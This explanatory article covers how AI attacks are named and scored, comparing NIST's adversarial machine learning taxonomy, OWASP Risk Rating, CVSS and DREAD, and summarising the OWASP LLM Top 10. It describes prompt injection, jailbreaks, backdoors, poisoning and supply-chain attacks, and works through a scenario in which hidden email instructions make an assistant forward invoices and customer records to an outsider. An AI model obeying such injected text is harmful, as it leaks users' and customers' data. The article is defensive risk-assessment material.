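# Risk scores and shared taxonomies for attacks on AI: the OWASP LLM Top 10, MITRE ATLAS and the limits of ranking model risks by number

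## What are risk scores and attack taxonomies for?

An attack taxonomy is an agreed set of named categories for attacks on computer systems. A risk score is a number or grade used to rank security problems. Security teams have used both for ordinary software for about twenty years and now apply them to AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and the classifiers that filter email.

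Suppose a small company runs a customer-service chatbot, and its security team knows of three problems but can fix only one this week. People can feed the chatbot text that overrides its instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The model that sorts the company's email was downloaded from a public site, and nobody can say who trained it. One of the underlying software libraries is out of date and has a published flaw.

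Engineers first need shared names for attacks. A report that "the bot got tricked" could describe several faults that need different repairs, but an engineer who knows the term "prompt injection" can look up other people's incidents and the defences they tried. The terminology still varies. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report notable differences between the communities that deal with AI security, and they wrote their taxonomy partly to bridge them.

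The team also needs more than names to decide which problem to fix first. The library comes with a score, because a published software flaw normally has a CVE (a public identifier for that flaw) and a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The downloaded model has neither, since nobody has yet found anything wrong with it. A team that sorts its problems by score will fix the library first, whether or not it is the most dangerous of the three.

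Four organisations publish most of the lists and scores such a team would use. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that writes technical standards and guidance. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is a US-based non-profit association that owns and manages CVSS. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security, including a ranked Top 10 of risks to applications built on language models. MITRE is a US non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government and maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the goals and methods of attackers who target AI.

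### Severity, likelihood and risk

Most of the vocabulary predates current AI systems. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody or something could exploit. The weakness can be in procedures as well as software, as when a company never checks where its models come from. A threat is an event or circumstance, such as an attack or a power failure, that could do harm through the system.

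Impact is the harm done if an attack succeeds, including harm to people outside the organisation. Likelihood is the probability that an attack is tried and succeeds within a stated period. The figure means little without the period, because an attack that is improbable this week may be close to certain over five years. NIST describes a three-step estimate. Assessors first judge how likely somebody is to start the attack, looking at the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. They then judge how likely the attack, once started, is to do harm, and finally combine the two. If a team puts the chance of an attempt this year at one in two, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at one in five, the likelihood for the year is one in ten.

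Risk combines likelihood and impact for a particular system and owner. Severity is how bad a flaw would be if exploited, however likely that is. People confuse the two often enough that FIRST used a section heading in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) to state that the score "Measures Severity, not Risk", as it had for the previous version. NIST, which runs the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same warning in its *Vulnerability Metrics*.

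Suppose the outdated library has a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the machine over a network take full control of it, which is about as severe as flaws get. If the library runs only on an offline computer in a locked room, the risk is low because hardly anyone can use the flaw. If someone copies the library to the company's public web server, the risk jumps even though the flaw is no more severe than before.

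Even standard-setters use the word "severity" in different senses. NIST treats severity as dependent on context, so a flaw on a payroll server can be more severe than the identical flaw on a machine that holds nothing of value. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the basic CVSS score as a "system-agnostic, worst-case severity", which is the same for both machines until their owner adds local information. When two reports disagree about a flaw's severity, they may be using the word differently.

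Priority, finally, is the order in which the team deals with its problems. It depends mainly on risk, but also on how much work each fix takes. An hour's work on the library may sensibly come before a larger risk that would take three months to reduce. The problems also interact, because an attacker can reach some flaws only after exploiting others. NIST therefore considers it more useful to analyse a set of vulnerabilities together than one at a time. For example, an injected prompt might let an outsider reach the flawed library, and two separate scores would not show this.

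Attackers may respond to a defense by switching targets or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. If the team blocks prompt injection, an attacker who wants the customer records may turn to the library instead. The team's likelihood estimates can therefore be wrong within days, partly because of its own fix. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise measurements, and that their results reflect the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors.

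### Which arithmetic a score allows

NIST defines risk as typically a function of impact and likelihood, but its model does not specify which function. Averaging and multiplying are the obvious candidates. Whether either gives a meaningful result depends on the kind of numbers used. The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguishes four kinds.

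A taxonomy is a nominal scale, meaning that it sorts things into classes without ranking them, even when the classes are numbered. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, indirect prompt injection has the identifier NISTAML.015 and membership inference has NISTAML.033, but the numbers don't indicate which is worse. Analysts can do little more with these classes than count the incidents in each and find the most common one.

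An ordinal scale adds an order but no distances. Low, Medium and High form one, and writing them as 1, 2 and 3 does not change that. Stevens allowed a median on such a scale but no mean. The reason is easiest to see in an example. Three reviewers grade two of the team's problems:

| Problem | Grades | Median | Mean if Low, Medium, High = 1, 2, 3 | Mean if Low, Medium, High = 1, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
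| Prompt injection | Low, High, High | High | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Outdated library | Medium, Medium, Medium | Medium | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Both sets of numbers keep the grades in order, and the reviewers never said how far apart the grades were. Prompt injection ranks first by mean with the first set, but the library ranks first with the second, so the ranking by means depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The ranking by medians is the same with either set.

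On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, so means and differences make sense, and a week that was warmer on average in Celsius was also warmer in Fahrenheit. Ratios change when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

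A ratio scale, such as length, money lost or a count of attacks, has a true zero, so it makes sense to multiply its values or say that one is twice another. A one-in-ten chance of losing $200,000 has an expected loss of $20,000, which is double that of a one-in-fifty chance of losing $500,000. This calculation is sound because probability and dollars both have a true zero. If they are replaced with grades from 1 to 5, the grades can still be multiplied, but the product no longer has a definite meaning.

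Some statisticians do not accept Stevens's scheme as a rulebook. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use it, for instance to decide what statistical software should permit, ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Their objection is fair when the four types are used to forbid calculations outright, but it does not make the means in the example above valid. A team can check this without the theory by trying another set of labels that keeps the same order. If the ranking changes, it depended on the choice of labels.

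NIST describes CVSS as supplying a "qualitative measure of severity", although its scores look like measurements because they run from 0 to 10 with one decimal. A flaw that scores 9.0 ranks above one that scores 4.5, but it isn't necessarily twice as severe.

### Names for attacks on AI

NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues in March 2025, under the number AI 100-2, and the agency was still listing that edition among its AI security resources in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026). It covers adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of AI systems. The authors first separate predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. They then classify each attack along four axes:

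- **The attacker's goal.** The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong or attacker-chosen outputs (an integrity violation), or to extract confidential information (a privacy compromise). Generative AI adds misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has imposed.
- **The stage of the life cycle.** Some attacks happen while developers train the model and others after they deploy it.
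- **Access.** An attacker may control training data, the model itself, its source code or the documents it reads. Many attackers can only send it queries.
- **Knowledge.** In a white-box attack the attacker knows the system fully, in a black-box attack hardly at all, and gray-box attacks lie between.

The last two axes affect how likely an attack is, because many more people can try an attack that needs only a web browser than one that needs write access to the training data.

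Evasion is an attack on a deployed model in which somebody alters an input so that the model misreads it. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Criminals seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Published papers alone may therefore be a poor guide to how likely different attacks are.

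In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes some of a model's training data. Some publishers distribute large training sets as lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to poison one cheaply by buying a few of the listed domains and replacing their content. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets (2017), the first backdoor poisoning attack, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch.

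Two attack classes aim at confidential information. Model extraction uses queries to work out a model's architecture or parameters, often to prepare for a stronger attack. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

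Many attacks on language models work because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developers meant it to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user of an application types text that overrides the designer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later read, and the victim is often the user. Prompt injection can do more damage when the model is an AI agent, which takes actions through tools, because the injected text can then steer those actions.

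Supply-chain compromise means tampering with something that a model or application takes from others. The supply chain includes training data, libraries, tools and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker can publish a useful model with a backdoor, and researchers have shown that such backdoors can persist through further training by the new owner, even training meant to make the model safer. The new owner may also be unable to audit the weights the way programmers audit open-source code.

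The main classes fall on the axes roughly as follows.

| Attack class | Stage | Typical goal | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Control of inputs, or queries |
| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Training, with the trigger at deployment | Integrity | Training data and later inputs, or the model or its code |
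| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | Misuse | Queries |
| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Any of the four | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | A document or page that the model reads |
| Supply-chain compromise | Usually before the victim obtains the part | Any of the four | The model, data or code at its source |

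The attack classes overlap. A downloaded model with a hidden trigger is both a backdoor and a supply-chain compromise, because the first term describes what the attacker planted and the second describes how it arrived. An organisation that tallies incidents by class can easily count such a case twice.

Of the team's three problems, the taxonomy covers the chatbot and the downloaded model. It mostly excludes the outdated library, since Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional software attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. They also "deliberately" do not address how organisations should make decisions in light of the attacks they describe, and they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk because they say it depends too much on the application.

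## How is a severity score calculated for an AI attack?

NIST's taxonomy names attacks but doesn't score them, so a team that wants scores usually borrows a method made for ordinary software. The two best known are OWASP Risk Rating and CVSS. Assessors using OWASP Risk Rating score sixteen factors to get a risk level for a particular organisation. CVSS rates the flaw itself from 0 to 10, based on how assessors describe it.

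Suppose a small company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send messages on its own. An outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant to find invoices and customer records in the mailbox and forward them to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, and the attacker never has to log in to anything.

### OWASP Risk Rating

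SimpleRisk, a vendor of risk-management software, credits OWASP's scoring method to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, who designed it for web applications. Assessors average the factor scores for likelihood and for impact, convert each average into a level, and look up the resulting risk in a grid. They don't multiply the two, although OWASP starts from the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact".

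Assessors first describe who might attack, by what method, through which weakness, and what the business would lose. If several groups might attack, OWASP advises assuming the worst case. Assessors then score eight likelihood factors, four about the threat agent (the group of attackers) and four about the vulnerability. Every factor has a few described options, each scored from 0 to 9.

For the email assistant, the likelihood scores might look like this:

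| Factor | Ends of the scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | No technical skills (1), security penetration skills (9) | 5 | The expected attackers are email fraudsters, who are roughly "advanced computer users" |
| Motive | Low or no reward (1), high reward (9) | 4 | A reward is possible, but attackers can't tell what the mailbox holds |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources needed (0), none needed (9) | 9 | The attacker needs only the employee's address |
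| Size of group | Developers or system administrators (2), anonymous Internet users (9) | 9 | Anyone can email the company |
| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible (1), automated tools available (9) | 7 | An attacker can send test messages and watch for replies |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical (1), automated tools available (9) | 5 | The attack is ordinary text, though the assistant may ignore it |
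| Awareness | Unknown (1), public knowledge (9) | 9 | NIST and others have published descriptions of the attack |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection (1), not logged (9) | 8 | The mail server logs sent messages, but nobody reviews the log |

The scores add up to 56, so the average is 7.0. OWASP rates a score below 3 as Low, from 3 to below 6 as Medium, and 6 or above as High, so the likelihood is High.

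Impact also has eight factors. Four describe the technical damage and four the damage to the business, and assessors average each group separately.

| Factor | Ends of the scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Minimal non-sensitive data (2), all data (9) | 7 | The mailbox holds a lot of critical data, but not everything the company has |
| Loss of integrity | Minimal slightly corrupt data (1), all data totally corrupt (9) | 1 | The attack copies mail and alters almost none of it |
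| Loss of availability | Minimal secondary services (1), all services lost (9) | 1 | Email keeps working |
| Loss of accountability | Fully traceable (1), completely anonymous (9) | 7 | The outside address leaves a trail, but it may be a throwaway account |
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of the fix (1), bankruptcy (9) | 7 | A fraudster with real invoices could divert a payment large enough to hurt the year's profit |
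| Reputation damage | Minimal (1), brand damage (9) | 4 | A major customer might leave |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation (2), high-profile violation (7) | 5 | Leaking customer records would be a clear violation of privacy rules |
| Privacy violation | One individual (3), millions of people (9) | 5 | The mailbox has personal details of a few hundred people |

The technical average is 4.0 and the business average is 5.25, and both are Medium. OWASP tells assessors to use the business figure if they have good information about it, and the technical figure otherwise. They then read the result from this grid:

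| | Likelihood Low | Likelihood Medium | Likelihood High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact High** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Impact Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Impact Low** | Note | Low | Medium |

High likelihood and Medium impact give a rating of High. OWASP calls this "overall risk severity", but in NIST's terms it is a risk level because it includes likelihood.

Two of the business scores are easy to dispute. Nobody at the company has counted the people mentioned in the mailbox, and if there are thousands, the privacy score rises from 5 to 7. If the leak would make the news, the non-compliance score also rises from 5 to 7. With both changes, the business average becomes 6.25, which is High, and the overall rating goes from High to Critical.

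The same amount of doubt about likelihood has no such effect. Lowering both skill level and ease of exploit from 5 to 3 would reduce the average only to 6.5, which is still High. Two changes of two points move likelihood by half a point because it averages eight factors, but they move business impact by a whole point because it averages four. Each business score therefore counts twice as much as each likelihood score, and the business scores are the ones a security team is least able to supply without help from the rest of the company.

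OWASP's worked example shows how much can depend on the business impact scores. The likelihood average is 4.375 (Medium) and the technical impact is 7.25 (High), which would make the risk High. But the business impact is only 2.25, so OWASP rates the risk Low. Seven of the sixteen scores in the example match none of the listed options, so OWASP evidently doesn't treat those options as the only allowed values. Motive, for instance, gets a 2, although the options are 1, 4 and 9.

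Assessors have long argued about the skill factor. Many read it as the skill an attack requires, but a contributor on OWASP's old wiki insisted that it means the expected skill of potential attackers. Prompt injection takes hardly any skill, so someone who misreads the factor would score it 1, and the risk would look smaller because the attack is easy. In the example above, this would lower the likelihood average from 7.0 to 6.5. OWASP now refuses edits on the subject, and a disclaimer at the top of its page points readers to other methods that are "more mature, popular, or well established".

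Companies can also add factors, change the options or weight some factors more heavily. A company with many AI agents might add a factor for what an agent can do without human approval. OWASP suggests tuning the scores until they agree with the ratings of a team of experts. This makes the method more consistent, but a company can't use the tuned scores to find the experts' mistakes. OWASP accepts that many teams will think through the factors without calculating a score, and intends the full procedure for teams that must defend their ratings or make them repeatable.

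### CVSS and its base score

Many older software flaws have CVSS v3.1 scores. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* divides the metrics into three groups. Base metrics describe the flaw, temporal metrics describe things that change over time, such as whether exploit code is available, and environmental metrics describe the user's own systems.

In version 3.1 every option for a metric has a numerical weight. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, the calculation goes through an impact sub-score, an impact score and an exploitability score. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the equations are:

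- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A High loss counts as 0.56, a Low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0.
- Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.
- Base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

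If stolen mail is the only impact counted for the attack on the email assistant, the confidentiality loss is High and the other two losses are zero, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The attack works over the network, is simple, and needs neither an account nor help from a user. These four properties have the weights 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so exploitability is about 3.89. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to a score of 7.5.

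Mell, Spring and colleagues acknowledge in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that CVSS rests on expert opinion, and that critics had questioned its equation for unintuitive features that the specification does not justify. Nobody measured numbers such as 6.42 in real attacks. The researchers tested the equation against the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS and found that it represented those opinions within the error they measured. This supports the equation as a summary of what those experts think, but it can't show whether flaws with higher scores do more harm.

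FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the equation with a lookup table. It also has more detailed base metrics, of which there are now eleven:

| Base metric | What it describes | Options | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get past built-in defences | Low, High | Low |
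| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on particular conditions in the running system | None, Present | None |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None, Passive, Active | None |
| Vulnerable system: confidentiality, integrity, availability | Harm to the system that contains the flaw | High, Low, None for each | High, None, None |
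| Subsequent systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability | Harm to other systems | High, Low, None for each | None, None, None |

The last two rows replace Scope, a version 3.1 metric that recorded only whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists the attack requirements metric and the distinction between passive and active user interaction as additions.

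Assessors publish their choices as a string of abbreviations so that others can check them. In the string for the email assistant, for example, `AV:N` means that the attack vector is Network, and `VC:H` means that the vulnerable system's loss of confidentiality is High. The eleven choices in the table give a base score of 8.7. This is near the top of the High band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. Scores from 9.0 are Critical. For older version 2 scores, the NVD, NIST's vulnerability database, had no Critical band and rated everything from 7.0 to 10.0 as High.

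### What the base score leaves out

FIRST warns that the base score measures severity, not risk, so the score does not estimate how likely an attack is. The attack vector metric comes closest. FIRST rates flaws that attackers can reach over a network as more severe, partly because more people could attack them. But that is a general assumption about networks and is not based on evidence that anyone is attacking the flaw being scored.

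A threat metric called exploit maturity accounts for evidence of attacks, and it can be set to Attacked, Proof-of-Concept or Unreported. If nobody sets it, the calculation uses Attacked, so a base score published alone reflects the worst case for this metric.

Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its own systems by changing any base metric and by stating how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. If the company made employees approve every message before the assistant sent it, it could change user interaction from None to Active. If the mailbox received only newsletters, it could set the confidentiality requirement to Low. An organisation can also record that a failure could injure people, the most severe option for harm to subsequent systems.

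Only the organisation itself can supply most of this information. Vendors and public databases typically publish just the base score, labelled CVSS-B. A score that also uses threat and environmental metrics is labelled CVSS-BTE. FIRST strongly recommends adding these metrics, but a company that uses only the published score does not benefit from them.

Another group, the supplemental metrics, never affects the score. One of them records whether attackers could automate the attack against many targets, which seems very relevant to an injection that anyone can paste into a million emails. Teams may use this information as they like, but the email assistant scores 8.7 whether or not the attack can be automated.

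### Where the version 4.0 numbers come from

The base metrics alone allow 104,976 combinations, and the threat and environmental metrics bring the total to about 15 million. Experts couldn't rate them all, so FIRST sorted them into 270 groups whose members seemed about equally severe, and asked experts to compare combinations that represented the groups.

Simple rules assign each flaw to a group. For example, a flaw gets the most severe of three access levels if an attacker can reach it over a network and needs neither privileges nor a user's help. Other rules set two levels for the difficulty of the attack, five for harm to the vulnerable system (taking into account how much its owner cares about each kind of loss), three for harm to subsequent systems and three for exploit maturity. Multiplying 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 gives the 270 groups.

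FIRST used the comparisons to calculate an order from least to most severe. Experts then decided where each severity band should begin in that order, so that the bands would stay compatible with version 3. FIRST then fitted the groups in each band into that band's available scores. The Critical band has only eleven possible scores, from 9.0 to 10.0, while High has twenty.

The experts supplied the order and the boundaries, but the spacing of the numbers depends largely on how many decimal values each band contains. In Stevens's terms, the result is an ordinal scale.

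A last adjustment gives different scores to combinations within the same group. The most severe combination gets the group's full score. For any other, the calculation counts the single-step changes, such as from a High to a Low loss of integrity, that separate it from the most severe. For each kind of metric, it converts those steps into a fraction of the gap to the next group down, then averages the resulting amounts and subtracts the average from the group's score. FIRST intended these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so the experts may not have been able to distinguish two combinations whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

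Some users don't use a numerical score. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, turns the scoring system into decision tables that give a severity band.

### Metrics that fit the email assistant badly

The 8.7 depends on several choices that FIRST's definitions don't settle for an AI system. Changing one at a time has these effects:

| Reading of the attack | Base score | Band |
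|---|---|---|
| As in the table of base metrics | 8.7 | High |
| The injection works only some of the time (attack requirements: Present) | 8.2 | High |
| The employee must ask the assistant to summarise the inbox (user interaction: Passive) | 7.1 | High |
| Control of the assistant is a total loss of integrity (vulnerable system integrity: High) | 9.3 | Critical |

The integrity metric causes the biggest problem because only it changes the severity band. FIRST describes a loss of integrity mainly as unauthorised modification of data. The attack doesn't alter the stored mail, so an assessor could reasonably choose None. But the assistant now follows the attacker's instructions, and Vassilev and colleagues count attacker-chosen outputs as a violation of integrity. An assessor who follows their taxonomy would choose High, which raises the score to Critical.

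The attack requirements metric is also hard to apply to language models. FIRST's examples are a race condition, where the attacker must get the timing right, and an attack that requires a position on the network between two machines. A language model may obey an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, without any identifiable condition of this kind. Attack complexity doesn't cover this inconsistency either, because FIRST excludes the number of attempts from that metric.

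It is also unclear which system counts as the vulnerable one. FIRST treats a database that serves only a smart speaker as part of the speaker. But the mailbox serves the employee as well as the assistant, so an assessor could call it a separate system and record the stolen mail as harm to a subsequent system. That would move the attack into a different group and change its score.

Base metrics are also supposed to stay constant over time and across users. A flaw in a particular version of a library fits this description well, but whether an injection works can depend on the model version, the company's instructions to the assistant and the other text in the mailbox. If the provider updates the model overnight, yesterday's assessment may be out of date even though the company has changed nothing.

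CVSS was designed to record harms such as data theft. But *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) points out that many attacks on language models manipulate the model's decisions without causing a data breach or an outage. If a jailbroken chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions, it is hard to say which of the six CVSS impact metrics applies.

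### DREAD

DREAD is an older and simpler method that started at Microsoft. SimpleRisk describes it as a mnemonic for five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Assessors usually score each factor from 1 to 10 and take the average.

For the email assistant, assessors might give damage a 7, reproducibility a 5, exploitability a 9, affected users a 3 and discoverability an 8, for an average of 6.4. The 3 is for an attack that affects one employee. If they also count the few hundred people whose details are in the mailbox, they might raise it to 8, which brings the average to 7.4. Both readings are reasonable, and the term "affected users" fits either one.

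The usual explanation for why Microsoft had dropped DREAD by about 2008 is this kind of inconsistency, with different people giving the same threat different scores and then arguing about them. OWASP Risk Rating reduces the problem somewhat by describing its options in words, but people can still disagree about what counts as "easy" or "difficult". SimpleRisk still includes DREAD but says that customers don't use it often. Researchers still use it too, including Mansour Bahar and Wazan, who made it one of the four methods they applied to attacks on language models.

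### OWASP's draft scores for machine learning attacks

All these methods leave the scoring to whoever assesses a particular system or flaw. OWASP (2023) went further in its draft Machine Learning Security Top 10 and printed scores beside whole classes of attack. This list is separate from the OWASP LLM Top 10 and covers machine learning in general, including image classifiers and spam filters. The main scores in draft version 0.3 are:

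| Attack class | Exploitability | Detectability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | 5 (Easy) | 3 (Moderate) | 5 (Difficult) |
| Data poisoning | 3 (Moderate) | 2 (Difficult) | 4 (Moderate) |
| Model inversion | 4 (Moderate) | 2 (Difficult) | 4 (Moderate) |
| Membership inference | 4 (Moderate) | 3 (Moderate) | 4 (Moderate) |
| Model theft | 4 (Moderate) | 3 (Moderate) | 4 (Moderate) |
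| AI supply chain attacks | 5 (Easy) | 5 (Easy) | 4 (Moderate) |
| Transfer learning attack | 5 (Easy) | 1 (Difficult) | 5 (Difficult) |
| Model skewing | 5 (Easy) | 2 (Difficult) | 5 (Difficult) |
| Output integrity attack | 5 (Easy) | 3 (Moderate) | 3 (Moderate) |
| Model poisoning | 5 (Easy) | 3 (Moderate) | 3 (Moderate) |

The "Technical" scores appear under the heading "Impact", where a 5 should mean serious harm, but the 5 for input manipulation measures effort. The note beside it cites the knowledge of deep learning and image processing that the attack requires. The same attack is thus rated "Easy" to exploit and "Difficult" technically, and a team could mistake the second 5 for a measure of harm.

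Detectability has a similar problem. In OWASP's older list for web applications, it measured how easily an attacker could find the weakness, so a high score meant a greater risk. In the machine learning draft, the note on input manipulation describes how hard the attack is for the victim to notice. Supply chain attacks score 5 (Easy) for detectability, even though, according to the accompanying scenario, a tampered package can go unnoticed for a long time. A reviewer with the username planetlevel found the same mix-up in a draft of another OWASP list, where most of the detectability descriptions were about spotting attacks rather than finding vulnerabilities.

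The numbers also have different origins. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) explains that its scores for detectability, ease of exploit and impact came from an analysis of published CVEs in each category. But OWASP warned that these scores did not account for how likely anybody was to attack or how much an attack would harm a particular business. The machine learning scores are not based on such data. OWASP repeats under all ten charts that each is "only a sample based on the scenario below only".

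OWASP's first scenario for data poisoning is an attacker who slips mislabelled messages into a spam filter's training data. The exploitability score of 3 might suit a company that keeps this data on a well-guarded server, but it would be a poor guide for a model trained on web pages that anyone can edit. OWASP also gives no formula for combining the scores, and the order of the list doesn't follow from them, since data poisoning comes second despite having the lowest exploitability score of the ten.

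The draft has never become a finished standard. In July 2026 OWASP's project page still described it as a draft that was "being modified frequently", although Shain Singh, one of its lead authors, had last edited the front page of the project's wiki in August 2023. Another lead author, Rob van der Veer, founded the OWASP AI Exchange, a much larger guide to AI security and an OWASP flagship project. The guide's *AI Security Overview* recommends several OWASP AI resources by name, including the LLM Top 10, but not the machine learning list.

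## What does the OWASP LLM Top 10 cover, and how is it ranked?

OWASP's list for applications built on language models has gone through three full editions, unlike the machine learning draft. OWASP (2026) reported in a press release that the newest edition was downloaded more than 10,000 times within 48 hours. OWASP is not a regulator and its lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat its material as a baseline, according to Respan, a company that sells tools for testing AI agents.

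Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates version 0.5 of the list to May 2023 and version 1.1 to October 2023. The edition labelled 2025 came out in November 2024. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026, although some copies and news reports give the date as 4 August.

### The ten entries

Respan matches the entries across editions like this:

| Entry in 2026 | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
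|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

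Several entries had narrower names in 2023. For example, unbounded consumption was called "model denial of service" and misinformation was called "overreliance". OWASP also removed two 2023 items as separate entries, merging model theft into unbounded consumption and dividing insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain.

Eight entries changed rank in 2026. Excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation rose, and improper output handling fell. The other six kept their 2025 order relative to each other, and any that changed rank did so only because of those four moves. Supply chain, for instance, dropped from third to fourth because excessive agency passed it.

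Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions. In one OWASP scenario, quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), an attacker plants text in a support ticket or issue tracker. An employee's assistant reads the text and follows the instructions in it with the employee's access, which may be enough to copy private code or a whole database. The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and injections that an assistant saves to its long-term memory and follows again in later sessions.

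Sensitive information disclosure occurs when an application reveals confidential data to people who shouldn't have it. Many cases are mundane, such as when a company connects its assistant to a shared drive that holds more than anyone realised, and the assistant shows a salary file to whoever asks. OWASP also cites a 2023 attack, described in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, that made a version of GPT-3.5 emit over 10,000 memorised training examples for about $200. The 2026 text includes logs, reasoning traces and response times among the places where data can leak.

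Excessive agency means an application lets its model do more than the job requires. A tool meant only for reading a mailbox might also be able to send mail, or an assistant might delete files without anyone's approval. The entry rose three places because companies now use many more agents, though according to NTTデータ先端技術, OWASP added little to the entry's text. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, dislikes the higher ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system with less agency is also less able to find and repair its own security holes.

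The supply chain entry covers models, data, libraries and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model). Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads the file. In a newer attack called "slopsquatting", criminals register package names that coding assistants tend to invent, then wait for a developer to install one. OWASP widened the entry in 2026 to include model files that differ from what their publisher described.

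The data and model poisoning entry covers training data, the model itself and the material the model later retrieves. It now includes attacks that use fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to remove the model's safety behaviour. A backdoored model might pass every routine test because the testers don't know the trigger. Poisoning is expensive to undo because the owner may have to retrain or replace the model.

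Unbounded consumption is the failure to limit how much computing a user can trigger. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can become hundreds of operations, including repeated model calls and retries of failed steps. The application's owner pays for these operations, while the attacker pays almost nothing. OWASP used to present unbounded consumption mainly as a way to knock a service offline, but the 2026 entry focuses on this difference in cost, which limiting the number of requests does little to fix.

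Misinformation is false or misleading output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who loses three hours because a coding assistant reported a critical flaw that doesn't exist. In 2025 OWASP was mostly concerned with users who trusted fluent answers too much. It now also stresses automated workflows, where another program may use a wrong answer before anyone reads it.

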